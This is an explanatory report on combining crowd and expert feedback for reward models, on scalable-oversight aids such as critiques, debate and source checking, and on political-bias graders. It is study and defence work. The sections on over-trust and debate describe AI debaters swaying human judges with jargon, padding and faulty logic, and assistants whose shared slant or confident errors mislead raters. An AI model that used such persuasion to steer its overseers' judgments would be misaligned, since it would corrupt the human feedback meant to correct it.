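An expert who is right 85% of the time has a weight of 1.73. Four crowd raters who are each right 60% of the time have a combined weight of 1.62, and five have 2.03. If all four disagree with the expert, the expert's answer has a 53% chance of being the better one. If all five disagree, the crowd's answer has a 57% chance. Because these chances are close to even, a developer who needs a reliable label in such cases should ask another expert.

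*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) uses the same rule to combine feedback from several trainers of an AI agent, although the trainers were simulated.

The formula assumes that the developer knows each rater's accuracy, but developers usually estimate it from a small test. An expert who gets 17 of 20 gold items right has an estimated accuracy of 85%, with a 95% interval from about 64% to 95%. The corresponding weights are 0.57 and 2.9, so this expert could count as much as anywhere from one and a half to seven crowd raters. A perfect score of 20 would give an infinite weight. Adding one right and one wrong answer to everyone's record avoids this and gives the perfect scorer a weight of 3.04.

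The assumption of independence causes more trouble, because it fails when crowd raters miss the same faults. Their accuracy on a specialist fault may be 30%, which gives them a negative weight, so each vote for an answer would count as evidence against it. The same raters may be right 90% of the time about a missing paragraph, so a single weight per rater will be wrong for at least one of these kinds of fault.

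### Estimating accuracy when gold labels are scarce

Gold labels are expensive, so developers often estimate raters' accuracy from the pattern of agreement among them. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic method in 1979. For raters who call answers "faulty" or "sound", it works like this:

1. Take the share of raters who called an answer faulty as a first estimate of the probability that it is faulty.

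2. Treat these estimates as if they were true, and calculate each rater's hit rate and false-alarm rate. With more than two labels, this becomes a table, the confusion matrix, of how often the rater gives each label for each true one. Also calculate π, the overall share of faulty answers.

3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is faulty:

   P(faulty | votes) = F / (F + S)

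   F = π × the product of each rater's probability of giving that vote to a faulty answer

   S = (1 − π) × the same product for a sound answer

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

The method works well when the unreliable raters are careless. They make errors on different items, so they often disagree with raters who agree with one another, and the method gives them less weight. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, tested it on real crowd labels of personal attacks in Wikipedia comments. They built a pool from the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least. A model trained on majority labels reached 84.9% accuracy, compared with 91.6% for one trained on Dawid-Skene labels.

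#### How the method fails on a blind spot

In the following invented example, four crowd raters and one expert judge 100 answers, half of them about law:

| Kind of answer | Number | Each crowd rater says | The expert says |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, sound | 30 | Sound | Sound |
| General, visible fault | 20 | Faulty | Faulty |
| Legal, sound | 30 | Sound | Sound |
| Legal, wrong deadline | 20 | Sound | Faulty |

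One rater in five objects to each wrong deadline, so the first estimate is a 20% chance that the answer is faulty. Step 2 then estimates a hit rate of 83% and no false alarms for each crowd rater, and a false-alarm rate of 21% for the expert. In step 3, the estimated chance that each deadline answer is faulty drops to 0.1%, and after a few more rounds it is practically zero.

By the end, the method estimates that the crowd raters are right 100% of the time and the expert 80%. In fact, the expert judged every answer correctly, while each crowd rater was right 80% of the time and missed the 20 wrong deadlines.

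#### Anchor items and separate weights by subject

The developer can correct this with anchor items, which are gold items whose labels stay fixed throughout the calculation. Suppose independent experts have confirmed that five of the 20 deadline answers are faulty. The developer can also estimate each rater's hit and false-alarm rates separately for legal and general answers. The table shows the final estimate for the deadline answers that are not anchors:

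| Chance that the answer is faulty | No anchors | Five anchors |
|---|---|---|
| One set of rates per rater | About 0% | Under 1% |
| Separate rates for legal answers | 20% | Approaches 100% |

Anchors alone barely help here. The crowd raters still catch 20 of the 25 faults that the method identifies, so their unanimous approval still outweighs the expert's rating. Separate rates alone do not change the estimate, because the legal labels are equally consistent with the crowd missing the fault and with the expert being too strict.

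When the developer does both, the anchors show that the crowd raters approve every wrong deadline. Their approval of a legal answer then no longer counts as evidence that the answer is sound, and the expert's verdict determines the result. The estimate rises from 20% to 40%, 55% and 66% in successive rounds, and eventually approaches 100%.

The anchors must include specialist faults that the crowd might miss, and should also include sound specialist answers to catch an expert who really is too strict. The anchor labels must come from people outside the pool being weighted. Splitting the work into many narrow subjects gets expensive. Twenty anchors in each of 20 subjects would require 400 gold labels, or $9,400 at the earlier estimate of $23.50 for a lawyer's judgment. It makes sense to start with the subjects where a planted-fault test found the largest gap between experts and the crowd.

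### Reward models that learn whom to trust

A developer can also estimate reliability while training the reward model. The Bradley-Terry formula needs one extra number, αₖ, for each rater k:

P(rater k prefers A to B) = σ(αₖ × (r_A − r_B))

With the scores from the earlier example, 1.2 for A and 0.4 for B, the rater's value of α changes the prediction as follows:

| α | Chance that the rater chooses A | Effect of the rater's choices on training |
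|---|---|---|
| 2 | 83% | Strong evidence for the chosen answer |
| 1 | 69% | The same as in the ordinary formula |
| 0 | 50% | None, because the choices look random |
| −1 | 31% | Evidence for the answer that the rater rejected |

Training adjusts the scores and each rater's α together. This α is higher for raters whose choices fit the emerging scores and negative for those who consistently contradict them.

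Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, tested this idea with simulated raters. Some usually chose the better option, some chose at random, and some usually chose the worse one. The researchers ran each mixture 200 times and checked whether the learned scores matched the true ones:

| Four simulated raters | Runs that found the right scores |
|---|---|
| Three reliable, one random | 100% |
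| Three reliable, one usually wrong | 100% |
| One reliable, three usually wrong | 0% |

In a robot-arm task where one of the four raters was usually wrong, the method succeeded about 85% of the time, roughly twice the rate of the best of the three rival methods.

The method fails completely with three wrong raters because reversing the sign of every score and every α leaves all the predictions unchanged, so the labels can't show which version is right. With the training procedure that Hosseini and colleagues recommend, the larger group determines which version the model learns. Crowd raters with a shared blind spot don't intend to mislead, but on pairs that depend on a legal deadline, their labels look the same as those of the wrong raters in the simulation. If a dataset consisted mainly of such pairs, the housing lawyer would get a negative α, and each of the lawyer's choices would push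 the reward model toward the wrong deadline. Hosseini and colleagues suggest outside anchors and context-dependent trust as future work.

*REALM* has the best evidence from real people, although it learns from category labels instead of preference judgments. It treats each label as a mixture:

P(rater i gives label y) = βᵢ × P_model(y) + (1 − βᵢ) / K

Here K is the number of possible labels and βᵢ is the rater's expertise, from 0 to 1. A rater with βᵢ = 1 follows the model's prediction, and one with βᵢ = 0 guesses at random. The method needs no gold labels and works even when each item has only one label, which leaves a majority vote or Dawid-Skene with nothing to combine.

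Ghiasvand and colleagues tested it on four datasets with real raters. In three of them, the raters varied widely in quality, and *REALM* beat every alternative in all 12 comparisons, by an average of 2.9 percentage points. The method made almost no difference in the fourth, where trained raters of similar quality had labelled emotions in Reddit comments. The researchers had again filled the pools with the best and worst raters, so a developer that has already screened its raters should expect a smaller gain.

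*REALM* also beat ordinary training in 152 of 162 comparisons with simulated raters. It worked even with one good rater and two poor ones, because the poor raters' errors didn't form a convincing alternative to the truth. Giving each rater a separate expertise value for each subject also worked in simulation. However, the estimates of expertise were much worse when there were only two labels. On one such dataset, the method estimated a rater's expertise at 0.28 when the true value was 0.9. This is a concern for preference data, where most judgments are a choice between A and B.

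Other methods apply similar ideas to preference judgments. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated the reliability of 227 real raters in MultiPref and reduced the influence of those whose choices consistently conflicted with the preferences the model was learning. That group could include both careless raters and an expert who disagrees with the crowd for good reason. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) alternate between estimating raters' reliability and estimating the underlying preference, much as Dawid and Skene did. If raters share a blind spot, neither method can detect it from their agreement alone.

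*Reliability-aware preference learning*, which Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan published in 2025, weights individual judgments instead of people. According to Hosseini and colleagues, it estimates each judgment's reliability and uses the estimate to set that judgment's influence on the reward model. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* motivates this kind of correction by identifying raters' unreliable judgments as a major reason why reward models overvalue length and agreement with the user. In principle, weighting judgments handles a blind spot better than weighting people, since a crowd rater may be reliable about clarity and unreliable about deadlines. But the developer still needs outside evidence of which judgments are hard for the crowd.

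### Sending only some items to experts

Weighting can't recover knowledge that none of an item's raters had, and hiring experts for every item is expensive. Developers can instead send experts only the items whose labels an expert is most likely to change.

*Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) tested this with real experts and crowd workers. It trained models to extract information, such as the treatments under study, from about 5,000 medical research abstracts. The F1 score, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model finds, rose by 3.5 points when the training data used expert labels for abstracts that a program had predicted would be difficult and crowd labels for the rest. Using the expert labels for randomly chosen abstracts instead helped much less.

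Newer systems give the easy items to a language model. *Selective Annotation via Data Allocation* (2024) sends the hard ones to experts, and produced better labels than rival ways of dividing the work. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on labels from a language model. It then uses the pattern of the reward model's scores to find labels that are probably wrong, sends those items to people, and repeats the process. The method matched the accuracy of a fully human-labelled dataset with 6–7% of the human work.

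The way a developer chooses the difficult items determines which errors it corrects. Suppose it has 1,000 pairs of answers, and 100 of them turn on a specialist fault. A crowd rater costs $1 per pair and an expert $23.50. The crowd rater is right on 90% of ordinary pairs but only 30% of specialist ones, while the expert is right on 90% of both. If errors are independent, the expected results are:

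| Plan | Cost | Ordinary pairs labelled correctly (of 900) | Specialist pairs labelled correctly (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One crowd rater for every pair | $1,000 | 810 | 30 |
| An expert for 200 random pairs, a crowd rater for the rest | $5,500 | 810 | 42 |
| An expert for 200 pairs chosen by subject, including 80 specialist ones, and a crowd rater for the rest | $5,500 | 810 | 78 |
| Two crowd raters for every pair, and an expert when they disagree | $6,800 | 875 | 47 |
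| An expert for every pair | $23,500 | 810 | 90 |

Sending the crowd's disagreements to an expert produces the most correct labels overall, even more than using an expert for every pair, because two extra people check the ordinary pairs. But it gets fewer than half of the specialist pairs right. The crowd raters agree on the wrong answer in 49 of those pairs, so no expert sees them. If the crowd's errors were correlated, as they usually are when raters share a blind spot, even more errors would never reach an expert.

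Choosing by subject avoids this problem if the developer knows which subjects are difficult. Planted-fault tests can identify them. The developer should also send experts a small random sample of pairs on which the crowd agrees. In this example, about 6% of the pairs on which two crowd raters agree are specialist pairs with the wrong label, so a sample of 100 would contain about six. If the experts often correct labels in one subject, the developer would know to assign more experts to it. *RLTHF* and similar systems need the same check, since a language model and its reward model can also miss the same faults.

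### Why political disagreement is not rater error

All these methods of estimating reliability assume that there is a right label and that raters who choose another are mistaken. That makes sense when raters are checking an eviction deadline, but not when they are judging whether protecting existing tenants is worth having fewer new flats.

Suppose six supporters and four opponents of the rent cap judge many pairs of answers, one for the cap and one against it. Each rater chooses the answer for their own side 90% of the time, so the answer for the cap wins 58% of the votes. If a developer applies Dawid-Skene, the method treats the larger group's view as correct. It estimates that supporters are right 90% of the time and opponents 10%, which gives them weights of 2.2 and −2.2. Because of the negative weight, an opponent's vote for the answer against the cap counts as evidence for the other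 answer. The 58% majority becomes near certainty that the answer for the cap is correct.

The same thing can happen on a smaller scale outside politics. Zhang and colleagues argue against treating disagreements about style or unclear tasks as just noise.

A developer has several alternatives:

| Method | Treatment of the two sides | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Count every rater equally | The larger side has more influence | The result depends on who happened to sign up |
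| Drop disputed pairs | Neither side's view enters the training data | The model gets no guidance on the most contested questions |
| Average each side separately | Both sides' views remain visible | The developer has to define the sides and choose a rule for combining them |
| Predict each rater's verdict | The developer can choose any mix of raters later | Someone has to choose the mix |
| Train several reward models in one | Different patterns of preference can coexist | The patterns may not correspond to political groups |

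Some evidence supports predicting each rater's verdict separately. Ghiasvand and colleagues cite 2022 work by Davani and colleagues in which models that did this outperformed models trained on majority labels. They also describe jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed the same year. The developer chooses which kinds of people sit on a simulated jury, and the model's output reflects that group. A developer could seat equal numbers of the cap's supporters and opponents, but would need enough labels from each group to predict their verdicts well.

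*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests the last method in the table. Its reward model contains four separate scoring parts and learns how to mix them for each case. Trained on human preferences about the behaviour of simulated robots, it had the highest average performance in all three groups of tasks, although not in every task. Disagreement about how a robot should walk is a distant model for political disagreement about issues such as rent control. The mix also depends on the behaviour being scored and not on who is asking, so the method does not guarantee each political side equal influence.

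For political answers, averaging each side's ratings separately is the easiest method to explain and check. The developer can then apply an explicit rule to the two averages, such as the equal-approval rule described earlier. If the groups differ in size, the ratings need to be weighted so that both sides have equal influence. With 30 supporters and 20 opponents, each supporter's rating gets a weight of 1/30 and each opponent's a weight of 1/20, so each side has a total weight of 1.

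The developer can still give careless raters less weight within each side. It should measure carelessness with factual gold items and repeated questions, never by how often someone disagrees with the other side. It should then rescale the weights so that each side's total is 1 again. As with entry tests, a large gap between the two sides' scores on the gold items may mean that some of the gold labels depend on opinion.

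## Helping non-experts judge with AI assistance

Sending only the hard items to experts saves money, but a developer still pays an expert for each one, and some subjects have few experts. Developers can instead give ordinary raters an AI assistant that points out possible errors, argues both sides or finds sources. A rater who doesn't know the deadline for appealing against an eviction order may still identify it when the assistant shows them the statute.

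This work belongs to scalable oversight, a field that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. Its methods are still mostly at the research stage, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a leading AI company using them in production.

### The sandwiching test

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test these aids in 2021, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. Researchers call it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

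1. Choose a task on which the model does better than non-experts but worse than experts.

2. Have the non-experts work with the model until they trust their verdicts. They may not consult the experts or anything the experts have written.

3. Have the experts check the verdicts. The aid works if the non-experts' verdicts are as good as the experts' own.

In Cotra's example, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature.

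Bowman, Hyun and colleagues ran the first trials at Anthropic (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). People answered exam questions in many subjects and questions about a 5,000-word story, which they had five minutes to consult. They could chat freely with a model that often made mistakes.

| Share of answers correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
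| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone (best method) | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The teams beat both the people and the model working alone but fell well short of the experts. Each result rests on only four people, because the researchers excluded a fifth participant in each task who had outperformed the model without help. The trials were also lenient, because participants learned the right answer after every question, which raters in a real programme would not.

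Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and suggested a less encouraging explanation. On the exam questions, people were less likely to be right when their conversation with the model went beyond one exchange. They may simply have given their own answer when they knew it and accepted the model's when they didn't, which works only while people know things the model doesn't.

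In a new experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 lay people questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Accuracy rose from 55% to 71% after they talked to an AI model. But the model's first answer was right 75% of the time, so they would have done better by always accepting it. Developers should therefore compare assisted raters with both unassisted raters and the model alone.

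### Written critiques

In this method, a second model reads the answer and lists possible faults, ideally quoting the words at issue. The rater checks each objection, discards the unfounded ones and gives a verdict. A critique of the eviction answer might include the objection that it gives 30 days when the limit is 14, so the rater would know to look up the limit.

OpenAI researchers trained critics of this kind to review computer code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that the critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless". But the critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer of these false reports.

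More recent AI critics still make false objections. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of research papers. Three AI models raised more significant issues than the best-rated human reviewer, but roughly 82% to 86% of their points were correct, compared with 92% of the human's. Unlike a scientist, a lay rater may not be able to reject the incorrect points.

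Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested whether critiques help people judge work they couldn't do themselves. They gave 32 graduates, mostly full-time data annotators, multiple-choice questions from difficult Chinese exams in mathematics and English. Some worked alone, some saw two answers from an AI model, and some saw both the answers and two AI critiques of them.

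| Exam and model | People alone | With two AI answers | With answers and critiques | The AI critic alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 48% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 62% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 62% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 66% |

People given critiques outscored the critic in three of the four rows, which is encouraging. But most of the improvement came from seeing the answers. If each exam had 64 questions, which would fit the percentages, the effect of adding critiques ranged from two fewer correct answers to five more. Differences that small could easily be due to chance.

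The researchers also left out questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. The questions it always got wrong matter most for blind spots, because a critic from the same model is least likely to notice those errors.

### Debate

Debate gives the rater two opposing arguments instead of a list of faults:

1. The developer assigns two copies of a model opposite answers to the same question.

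2. Each copy argues for its answer and replies to the other over several rounds.

3. A lay judge reads the exchange and picks an answer.

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018, on the theory that it is harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one. Researchers usually compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested AI debate and an AI adviser on disputed factual claims about COVID-19. They recruited 34 people with mainstream views on the disease and 34 sceptics. Before and after each session, participants judged whether the claims were true. The AI debaters and adviser could cite scientific sources.

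| Judges' prior views | Debate: before and after | Single adviser: before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64% → 71% | 63% → 56% |
| Sceptical | 62% → 69% | 59% → 64% |
| All | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |

Debate improved both groups' accuracy by about seven points. The paper's abstract reports a much larger benefit for mainstream judges (15.2 points) than for sceptics (4.7), but these figures compare final accuracy after debate with that after the single adviser. The difference for sceptics was not statistically significant. The figure for mainstream judges is large mainly because the adviser misled them. When they started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, they stuck with it only 39.5% of the time. Rahman and colleagues also tested claims about climate change, but only with AI judges.

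A larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), followed in October 2026. It recruited 507 people to judge claims about little-known science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% after debate, but did not improve with a single adviser (51% to 49%). The final scores differ by nine points, but the percentages imply groups of only about 92 and 80 people, which is too few to rule out chance.

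Combining several people's votes, weighted by how confident they were, gave the best results, with accuracy rising from 46% to 65% after debate. Letting people discuss the debate added nothing. AI judges did not reliably benefit from debate. When the researchers told one model to hold a false general belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 13% to 8%. A developer therefore can't use AI judges to test a debate system meant for lay raters.

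### Source checking

A source-checking assistant splits an answer into factual claims, searches the web for each one and selects relevant quotations. It can also give its reasoning and a verdict, but the developer can hide both from the rater.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared different versions of such an assistant at Google DeepMind. Crowd raters judged whether single sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant was least confident. Unassisted raters were right about these 69.3% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the assistant alone.

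Showing raters the search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%, and this was the only version with a significant overall benefit. Versions that also showed the assistant's reasoning and verdicts helped more when the assistant was right, but made raters less accurate than raters with no assistance when it was wrong. Showing two opposing analyses, a one-round form of debate, had no significant effect.

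Jain and colleagues then let the assistant decide the sentences it was confident about and gave the rest to raters, along with quotations. Accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the assistant alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help. Some of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3% may reflect practice, because the assisted raters could have taken part in earlier rounds.

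By a later round, practice had raised unassisted raters' accuracy on the full set from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped raters, and showing them the assistant's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. An aid that helps new raters may therefore need to be changed or removed as they gain experience.

### Over-trust and persuasive errors

The harm from over-trust depends on how often the assistant is wrong:

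accuracy with help = q × a + (1 − q) × b

Here q is the share of items on which the assistant is right, a is the raters' accuracy on those items, and b is their accuracy on the rest. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) measured these quantities in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, an earlier experiment in which 80 crowd workers checked claims against different kinds of help:

| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
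|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's verdict and explanation | 87% | 35% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims, so overall accuracy was about the same with its explanations (74%) as with the passages (73%). Raters also took only one minute per claim with the explanations, compared with two and a half with the passages. But according to the formula, if raters behaved the same way on harder claims, explanations would do worse than passages once ChatGPT was right less than 70% of the time, and worse than no help below 35%. An assistant could easily fall below either level on specialist faults, even if its average accuracy is high.

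Showing people both sides reduced their over-trust in ChatGPT, but they lost much of the benefit when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found that arguments for both answers helped when the model was wrong but produced no significant gain overall. Letting people do their own research does not always solve the problem either. In their second experiment, people became more confident in a model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

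Persuasive presentation can influence judges without any false facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about who was guilty in detective stories. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative technique, such as needless jargon, padding or faulty logic. These techniques moved verdicts toward the side using them by 8.6 percentage points, and only 30% of the judges could identify that side. The researchers had kept only debates that swayed at least one AI model, so the effect might be smaller in ordinary debates.

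Speaking order had a large effect too. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the correct answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. A developer should randomise which side speaks first and have different raters see each order. Judges whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Making raters cite the evidence for their verdict may therefore help, although the link between citing evidence and accuracy was only a correlation.

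### An assistant that shares the model's slant

An assistant's suggestions can also shift raters' judgments toward its own answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers labelled text on subjective questions, some with suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions made workers more confident and moved their labels toward the model's, but didn't make them faster. When the researchers used those labels to evaluate the same model, its score on some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1.

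Suppose a developer's model favours rent caps, and the assistant helping the raters is built on the same model. The assistant may find nothing wrong with an answer that leaves out the fall in building permits, and a rater could easily take the lack of objections as a sign that the answer is fair. Using another company's model reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since different models often make the same mistakes, as they did on the Colombian law questions.

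Debate requires the assistant to argue both sides, but the assistant may not argue them equally well. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already agreed with. The experiment used only AI judges, so the effect on people is uncertain. But in a debate about rent caps, raters could mistake the model's greater persuasiveness on its preferred side for a stronger case.

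### Why framing is harder

Most of these experiments scored verdicts against a known answer, and none tested whether people noticed an omission. In the rent-cap example, a source checker would confirm answer B's figure for permits, because it is correct. But answer B omits the comparison with neighbouring towns, and an assistant that only checks each sentence would not flag that. Jain and colleagues chose to judge single sentences because reliable gold labels were easier to collect for them than for whole answers.

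Critiques and debate could do better, since a critic or an opposing debater can bring up the missing figure. But every short answer leaves out hundreds of facts, so a model could always point out another omission, and a lay rater may not know which ones matter. In Bowman and colleagues' trials, people also found the model less useful for questions of interpretation, where it tended to invent details or rely on weak evidence.

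Raters can check for some omissions by using the experts' list of essential facts, recommended earlier. For example, a rater can check whether the answer compares permits with those in neighbouring towns, and an assistant can help find the relevant sentence. The experts have to write the list independently of the assistant, or it may miss the same facts the assistant does. This approach is untested, and it doesn't cover emphasis, meaning how much space and weight an answer gives to each fact.

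### When assistance can replace an expert

A developer can let assisted raters replace experts for a particular fault if three conditions hold:

- The rater can confirm the fault by looking at the answer, a source or an expert's list, without having to trust the assistant.
- In a planted-fault test, assisted raters come within a preset margin of the experts and do better than the assistant alone.
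- On items where the assistant is wrong, assisted raters do no worse than unassisted ones.

Testing the third condition requires enough wrong advice to measure. The planted-error design in *EduPanel* is suitable because the raters had first judged everything without help. If assisted raters meet the other conditions but do no better than the assistant, the developer should consider whether it needs raters for that fault. If they fail the first or third condition, the developer should send the items to experts.

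Even when all three conditions hold, experts should keep checking a random sample of the verdicts. The sample must include items on which the raters and the assistant agree, because any blind spot they share would be there. The experts should judge before seeing the assistant's output, since they can over-trust it too. If they check 100 verdicts and find no errors, the developer can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3% (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At the earlier estimate of $23.50 per judgment, these checks would cost $2,350 per subject.

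The developer should repeat the full test whenever the assistant or the model being rated changes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes earlier research on four oversight games, including debate, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system became more capable. For political framing, experts should write the list of essential facts and keep judging a sample of whole answers, because no experiment has yet shown that lay raters with AI assistance can find what an answer leaves out.

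## Evaluating politically loaded answers with expert panels and automated graders

Experts can read only a small share of a model's political answers, so developers leave most of the judging to automated graders. Using a grader requires a written definition of bias and evidence that the grader applies it correctly. OpenAI, Anthropic and Forum AI have each published a political bias test that uses automated graders, with different definitions and evidence.

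Prompts can be slanted too. Suppose a user in the invented city asks, "Why are tenant activists allowed to destroy our housing supply with price controls?" The question assumes that the rent cap destroyed the housing supply, but the city's permit figures don't show that. A good answer has to correct the assumption without lecturing the user.

### OpenAI's five kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, mostly from US party platforms and cultural debates, with five versions of each prompt that range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looks for five kinds of bias and gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The examples here are invented:

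| Kind of bias | Definition | Example in an answer to the loaded question |
|---|---|---|
| User invalidation | Dismisses the user's view on political grounds, beyond correcting facts | "That is what landlords want you to think" |
| User escalation | Repeats and strengthens the user's slant | "Activists have wrecked this city" |
| Personal political expression | Presents a political opinion as the model's own | "I think the city should scrap the cap" |
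| Asymmetric coverage | Stresses one legitimate view or omits others when the user didn't ask for one side | Gives the fall in permits but not the slower rise in rents |
| Political refusal | Declines a political question without a valid reason | "I can't discuss housing policy" |

The older models o3 and GPT-4o had bias scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Neutral and mildly slanted prompts produced little bias, while charged prompts produced more, especially the liberal ones. The most common faults were personal opinions, asymmetric coverage and escalation.

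OpenAI wrote reference answers that followed its published rules for model behaviour, and used them to check the grader's scores while it refined the grader's instructions. Even these answers did not score zero. This is a reasonable way to test whether the grader applies the company's policy, but OpenAI published no figure for how often the grader agrees with human experts, so it is unknown how often the grader misses omissions.

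OpenAI also applied the method to real traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that 5.75% of US conversations with its Claude models touched on politics, policy or social issues. If ChatGPT's share were similar, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones. The share also changes with the news. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) puts it at about 10% on Election Day, although that count may have used a different definition of politics. The rate of bias across all responses can therefore rise or fall even when the model hasn't changed.

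### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's test, published in November 2025, measures whether a model helps opposite sides equally well. A pair of prompts might request one essay in favour of keeping the rent cap and another in favour of scrapping it. According to AiNews, the test has 1,350 such pairs across 150 topics and nine types of task, including persuasive essays, research questions and humour.

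In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reads both answers in a pair and decides whether one is better or they are similarly helpful. It judges arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations by thoroughness, clarity and accuracy. A pair counts as even-handed if the grader gives "similarly helpful" a probability above one half. Separate scores record refusals and how much an answer acknowledges opposing views.

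Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* listed the first results as 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) gave 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released in September, describes the model as slightly more even-handed than Opus 5. By October, Anthropic was reporting 99% for Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026).

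Small differences between these scores mean little. With 1,350 pairs, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, and more if results on the same topic are correlated. The score also doesn't show which side a model favours. At 95%, about 68 pairs are uneven. A model that gives conservatives the better answer in all 68 gets the same score as one that favours each side 34 times, although only the first leans to one side overall.

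### Why consistent graders can still be wrong

Anthropic tested the grader's reliability by having other models grade answers to 250 of the prompts. On even-handedness, GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 92% of pairs, and Claude Opus 4.1 agreed with it for 94%. Human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise, and Anthropic concluded that models were substantially more consistent than people.

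The percentages look high partly because graders rate most pairs even-handed. Two graders who each gave that verdict to 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Against this baseline, 92% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.55. Anthropic reports that value for GPT-5 and 0.76 for Opus 4.1. The human graders' kappa would be only about 0.17 if they had the same mix of verdicts, but Anthropic did not publish the mix. Anthropic acknowledges the imbalance and considers the human figure a better benchmark than the raw percentages.

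None of these figures measures how often the models agreed with the humans. Like human raters, models can agree with each other because they miss the same things, and the graders in *Whose Gold?* leaned toward crowd labels over expert ones. The human graders may also have had good reasons to disagree, such as different views on what makes an argument for a rent cap convincing.

Graders can agree on most pairs of answers while using different definitions. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that GPT-5 passed as a grader and Claude, grading the same pairs, failed. In some, one answer only acknowledged that the issue was complex and didn't do what the user asked. In others, one side got a deeper argument with more evidence. The two graders' results differed most for Llama 4, so its score depends heavily on the choice of grader.

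Equal quality is also an imperfect measure of fairness. If a model invents permit figures in both essays about the rent cap, the pair can still pass. When the evidence strongly favours one side of a factual dispute, a pair of honest answers can fail because one may have better evidence than the other.

### The objection that companies grade themselves

Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as they can't audit their own accounts. The company chooses the topics, the definition of bias, the grader and the results it publishes, and it has reasons to want a good score. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released its bias test while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI".

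Training on a grader's scores also risks over-optimization, as training on a reward model's scores does. OpenAI says it built its test for training as well as evaluation, and Anthropic trains Claude to treat political viewpoints with equal depth.

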